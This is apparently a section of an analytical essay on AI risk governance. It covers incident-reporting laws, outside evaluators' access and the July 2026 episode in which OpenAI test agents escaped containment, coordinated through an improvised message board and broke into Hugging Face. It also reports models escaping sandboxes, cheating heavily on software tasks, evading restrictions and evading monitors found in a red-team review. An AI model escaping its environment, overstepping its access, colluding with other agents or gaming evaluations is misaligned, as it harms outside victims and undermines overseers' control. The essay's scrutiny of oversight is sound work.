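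Deadlines can be just as flexible. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. The 30 days start when the company makes that judgment, not when employees start using the model. Anthropic published its risk analysis of Mythos Preview after 42 days of internal use. That would have missed a deadline counted from first use, but the company could meet its policy's deadline by reaching its conclusion later.

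### Who outside the company can act

The PHS had no outside body reviewing the Tuskegee study, and until recently most AI developers had none either. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few places had begun to require them by law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act all require the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks. These laws differ much more in what happens after something goes wrong.

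| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who receives the report | Strongest power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | The state attorney general can seek fines |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The state attorney general can seek fines, up to $1 million for a first violation |
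| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |

The Illinois law resembles the other two state laws and also takes effect in January 2027. The main difference, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's July 2026 commentary *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. These audits will be required whether or not anything has gone wrong. An auditor's finding is not an order, so its effect will depend on who reads it and what they can do about it.

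The European Commission has the most direct power to act. If it finds a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself and require the company to reduce the risk, limit sales or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is reportedly preparing to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, so these powers may soon be properly tested for the first time. American regulators can also use older laws, and the Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed both companies under its consumer-protection powers.

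New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2 percent of a developer's revenue for a year. Bad publicity might cost the developer more than the fine.

The incident rules also rarely apply to evaluation results, because they mostly cover cases where a model has already done harm or escaped control. Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report an incident if its model deceives it in a test designed to provoke deception. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases a powerful new model, but it does not have to delay the release if the summary is worrying.

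Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, which could make a voluntary if-then commitment enforceable. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic also uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements of this kind, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily break the law.

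### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Much of the relevant evidence is confidential, so regulators and readers cannot act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that when developers give outsiders access, they usually use private contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. It proposes four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

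METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has gained more access to Anthropic over time. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review covering a February 2026 risk report, drew on evidence that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In the risk analysis for Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show some outside reviewers the text it redacted and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate, which readers of the public version could not judge.

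In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees' access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. With four groups, one is more likely to notice a problem the others have missed, though the agreed scopes could all exclude the same problem.

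The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish or try to persuade the company. Delays could weaken even that limited influence. Anthropic took nine weeks to go from restricting Mythos Preview to selling a model of the same class to the public, so a report that arrived two months late would have been almost useless to anyone trying to influence the decision to sell.

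But evaluators inside a company may be able to tell whether an evaluation changed a launch decision, which outsiders cannot learn from a system card. If METR's staff can read launch plans written before the tests, they could compare them with what the company did afterwards.

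## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: warnings before and after disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer.) OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff had noticed beforehand, so this case shows who inside the company saw a warning and what they did about it, which a system card normally doesn't.

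### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had gone online without permission | OpenAI reports no response |
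| 27 June | On-call staff at OpenAI | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were using a message board and probing the internal network | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed flaws, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 11 July | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
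| 16 July | Hugging Face and its readers | An AI agent system had attacked the company, but nobody knew whose | Hugging Face published the news and reported it to law enforcement |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Something unusual was happening inside OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They were investigating the same incident | OpenAI blocked the evaluation completely |
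| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI published a preliminary account |
| 26 August | The public | Much fuller details, including the signs since late May | OpenAI published its technical report, and two outside groups published theirs |

The staff on call on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, traced an alert to the evaluation and identified the message board, but saw no need to stop. The responders on 5 July took corrective action, but they treated the problem as a set of software flaws rather than a problem with the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge that day were unaware of the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. The PHS may have had the same problem in 1965, when Anne Yobs seemed unaware of Gibson's earlier protest.

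OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. In its blog post, it concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report, published the same day, it writes "could have". The company also calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had already studied the incident and tuned the monitor to recognise this kind of behaviour.

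### Six days of outside investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

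Three researchers did this work in six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that their understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the last visit, when they received a much more complete dataset. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, these competent investigators would probably have given the public a misleading report.

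OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its plans for preventing a repeat. The researchers could therefore explain how the agents behaved, but they could not check who at OpenAI had known about it. The entries for late May, 27 June and 5 July rely on OpenAI's own account. They are easier to believe because they embarrass the company, but there may have been other warnings that it has not found or mentioned.

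METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR states that the report notes any important removals. METR also admits it worried that its work might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and the admission is to its credit, but an investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry.

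Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI chose both the investigators and what they saw, while METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI gave the investigators far more access than developers usually do but could have given them none.

### Public warnings before July

Anthropic had already reported similar behaviour in April. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a secured test computer. A simulated user had told it to try, but it then took further actions that worried the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) presented the escape as the reason Anthropic kept the model from the public. Anthropic did restrict access, but it was responding to its own tests on its own model, and other developers had no obligation to change anything.

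On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, which later played a smaller part in the intrusion. The model cheated so much on software tasks that METR could not measure its ability reliably. The Decoder reported that METR's estimate of the length of task the model could handle was either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR praised OpenAI for catching the cheating and sharing it openly.

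OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, two days before the intrusion. It disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes OpenAI as saying that the absolute number of such cases was low. The card also reported that in cybersecurity tests the models could not complete attacks on well-defended targets on their own. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's technical report concluded that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

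The two documents do not quite contradict each other, because an unreleased research model ran about 95 percent of the agents. But this points to a gap in what developers disclose. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so the public apparently had no system card for it, even though it did most of the damage.

There is little sign that these published warnings changed how OpenAI ran its internal tests. OpenAI gave the released version of GPT-5.6 what it called its most robust safeguards yet, but it deliberately ran the July evaluation without them to measure the models' full capabilities. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation.

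OpenAI had acted on a different warning, though, without outside pressure. The post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another internal model, built to work alone for long periods, which got around its restrictions and put its results on a public website. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from its failures, added monitoring, and restored limited access several weeks before publishing the post on 20 July, the day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident. So staff in one part of the company had recognised the danger of very persistent models and paused one, while the evaluations that led to the intrusion went ahead without that kind of monitoring.

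### What followed the disclosure

| What happened | Date | Status in early December | Do sources link it to the July disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Announced 18 August | Done | Yes, along with concern about a new model |
| OpenAI's second training pause | Announced 25–26 September | Announced, with no date for resuming | Only indirectly; it followed newer disclosures |
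| METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring | 22 October | Done | Indirectly; it tested the system in use on 21 July |
| Monitoring of all training runs of the strongest models | Reported in October | Done, by OpenAI's account | Partly; OpenAI began expanding its monitoring after the incident |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas | Confirmed in mid-October | Issued; investigation pending | Partly; they reportedly cover safety incidents |
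| Nonprofits' lawsuit | Filed 12 November | Pending | Not directly |
| European Commission investigations | Reported 4 December | Pending | Yes |

The first pause is the best candidate for an effect of the disclosure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in the company's safety framework.

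The second reason might have been enough by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal policy already committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached that threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had attributed Astra's delay to the model's abilities on 7 August.

The dates slightly favour the incident as the cause of the pause. OpenAI made its determination about Astra on 7 August, eleven days before the announcement. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, before that determination. The Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July. But OpenAI may have had evidence about Astra before its formal decision, so the dates are not conclusive.

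OpenAI paused much faster the second time. On Friday 25 September, it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer, and within hours it halted training of its latest models. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. These incidents were apparently less serious than the July intrusion, since the agents did not seem to have exposed any nonpublic information. OpenAI had a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by 17 November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among the models it had tested. The pause therefore did not delay new products for long, although OpenAI may have trained much of that model before September.

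### More incidents, and a second look at OpenAI's monitoring

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. The institute had given the agents internet access and had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. OpenAI's disclosure had evidently not yet changed how the institute worked, though it had had only a week to make changes.

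In late September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed several more episodes, including a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour. These include tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the cases are not known to have harmed anyone.

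In October, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began testing. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's statement in August that it had been monitoring "many of our frontier RL training runs" before the incident. The finding and the statement may concern different systems or dates, but without the review, readers would have had only OpenAI's account.

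OpenAI reported the same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Its August rule had covered runs with tools, starting from the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. The October statement is broader for the strongest models, but in it OpenAI does not say whether it still monitors the weaker ones.

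### Regulators and the courts

CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer-protection investigation that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The Hugging Face incident would clearly fit such a request, but the investigation could have started before anyone outside the companies knew about the incident.

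The European Commission's plans are more clearly linked to the disclosures. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies within the month, and noted that both had disclosed that agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research, so the Commission may first have to show that it has power over internal tests.

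Public Citizen and other nonprofits made the largest demand, though their lawsuit has the weakest connection to the incident. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

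None of this is corrective action yet. OpenAI itself chose to make every change known to have reduced the danger at the company, from stopping the evaluation to pausing training.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covers both sides of the dispute. OpenAI described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

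The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

An outsider cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, even from an evaluator it works with. But the dismissals could affect internal warnings whichever side is right. OpenAI's main remedy for the missed signals of May and June is clearer rules for escalating concerns, and employees will have to raise some of those concerns. If staff now think they could be fired for raising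 a problem in the wrong way, some will say less, because few people would take the risk that Buxtun took at the PHS.

### Did the disclosure lead to the action?

OpenAI announced its first pause 28 days after admitting responsibility, and published its technical report eight days after that. Other developers came forward within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had built a monitoring tool similar to OpenAI's new one. This response was far faster than the response to Tuskegee, and publishing the facts plausibly helped.

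A less favourable reading is that OpenAI made large changes only because its agents had harmed another company and the press had noticed. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since late May but had never paused the evaluation for more than a couple of days. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew it was involved. Once the two companies had compared evidence on 20 July, OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret. News organisations around the world covered the admission, and three days later *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported calls for the company to publish more.

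Some of the evidence fits neither reading. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after an internal alert, before they knew that their agents had attacked Hugging Face. They acted without prompting from an outside victim or the press, though the agents had by then also got deep into OpenAI's own systems, which gave the responders a good reason to act quickly. The earlier pause of the long-running model is a similar but milder case.

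It is hard to choose between these readings, mainly because several events happened close together. Between 16 July and 7 August, a victim came forward, OpenAI admitted responsibility, the press covered the story widely, other developers reported similar failures, and OpenAI decided that Astra might be critically dangerous. Any of these could have led to the pause. Orange County served as a comparison for Los Angeles, but there is no similar developer that published the same report about an attack with no victim.

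The case also has the same selection problem as Tuskegee, because a warning that OpenAI's staff acted on in time would have left little public record. The tens of thousands of cases now under review could allow a comparison between warnings that were acted on and warnings that weren't, if the companies published when someone first noticed each case, whether it harmed an outsider, and what changed as a result.
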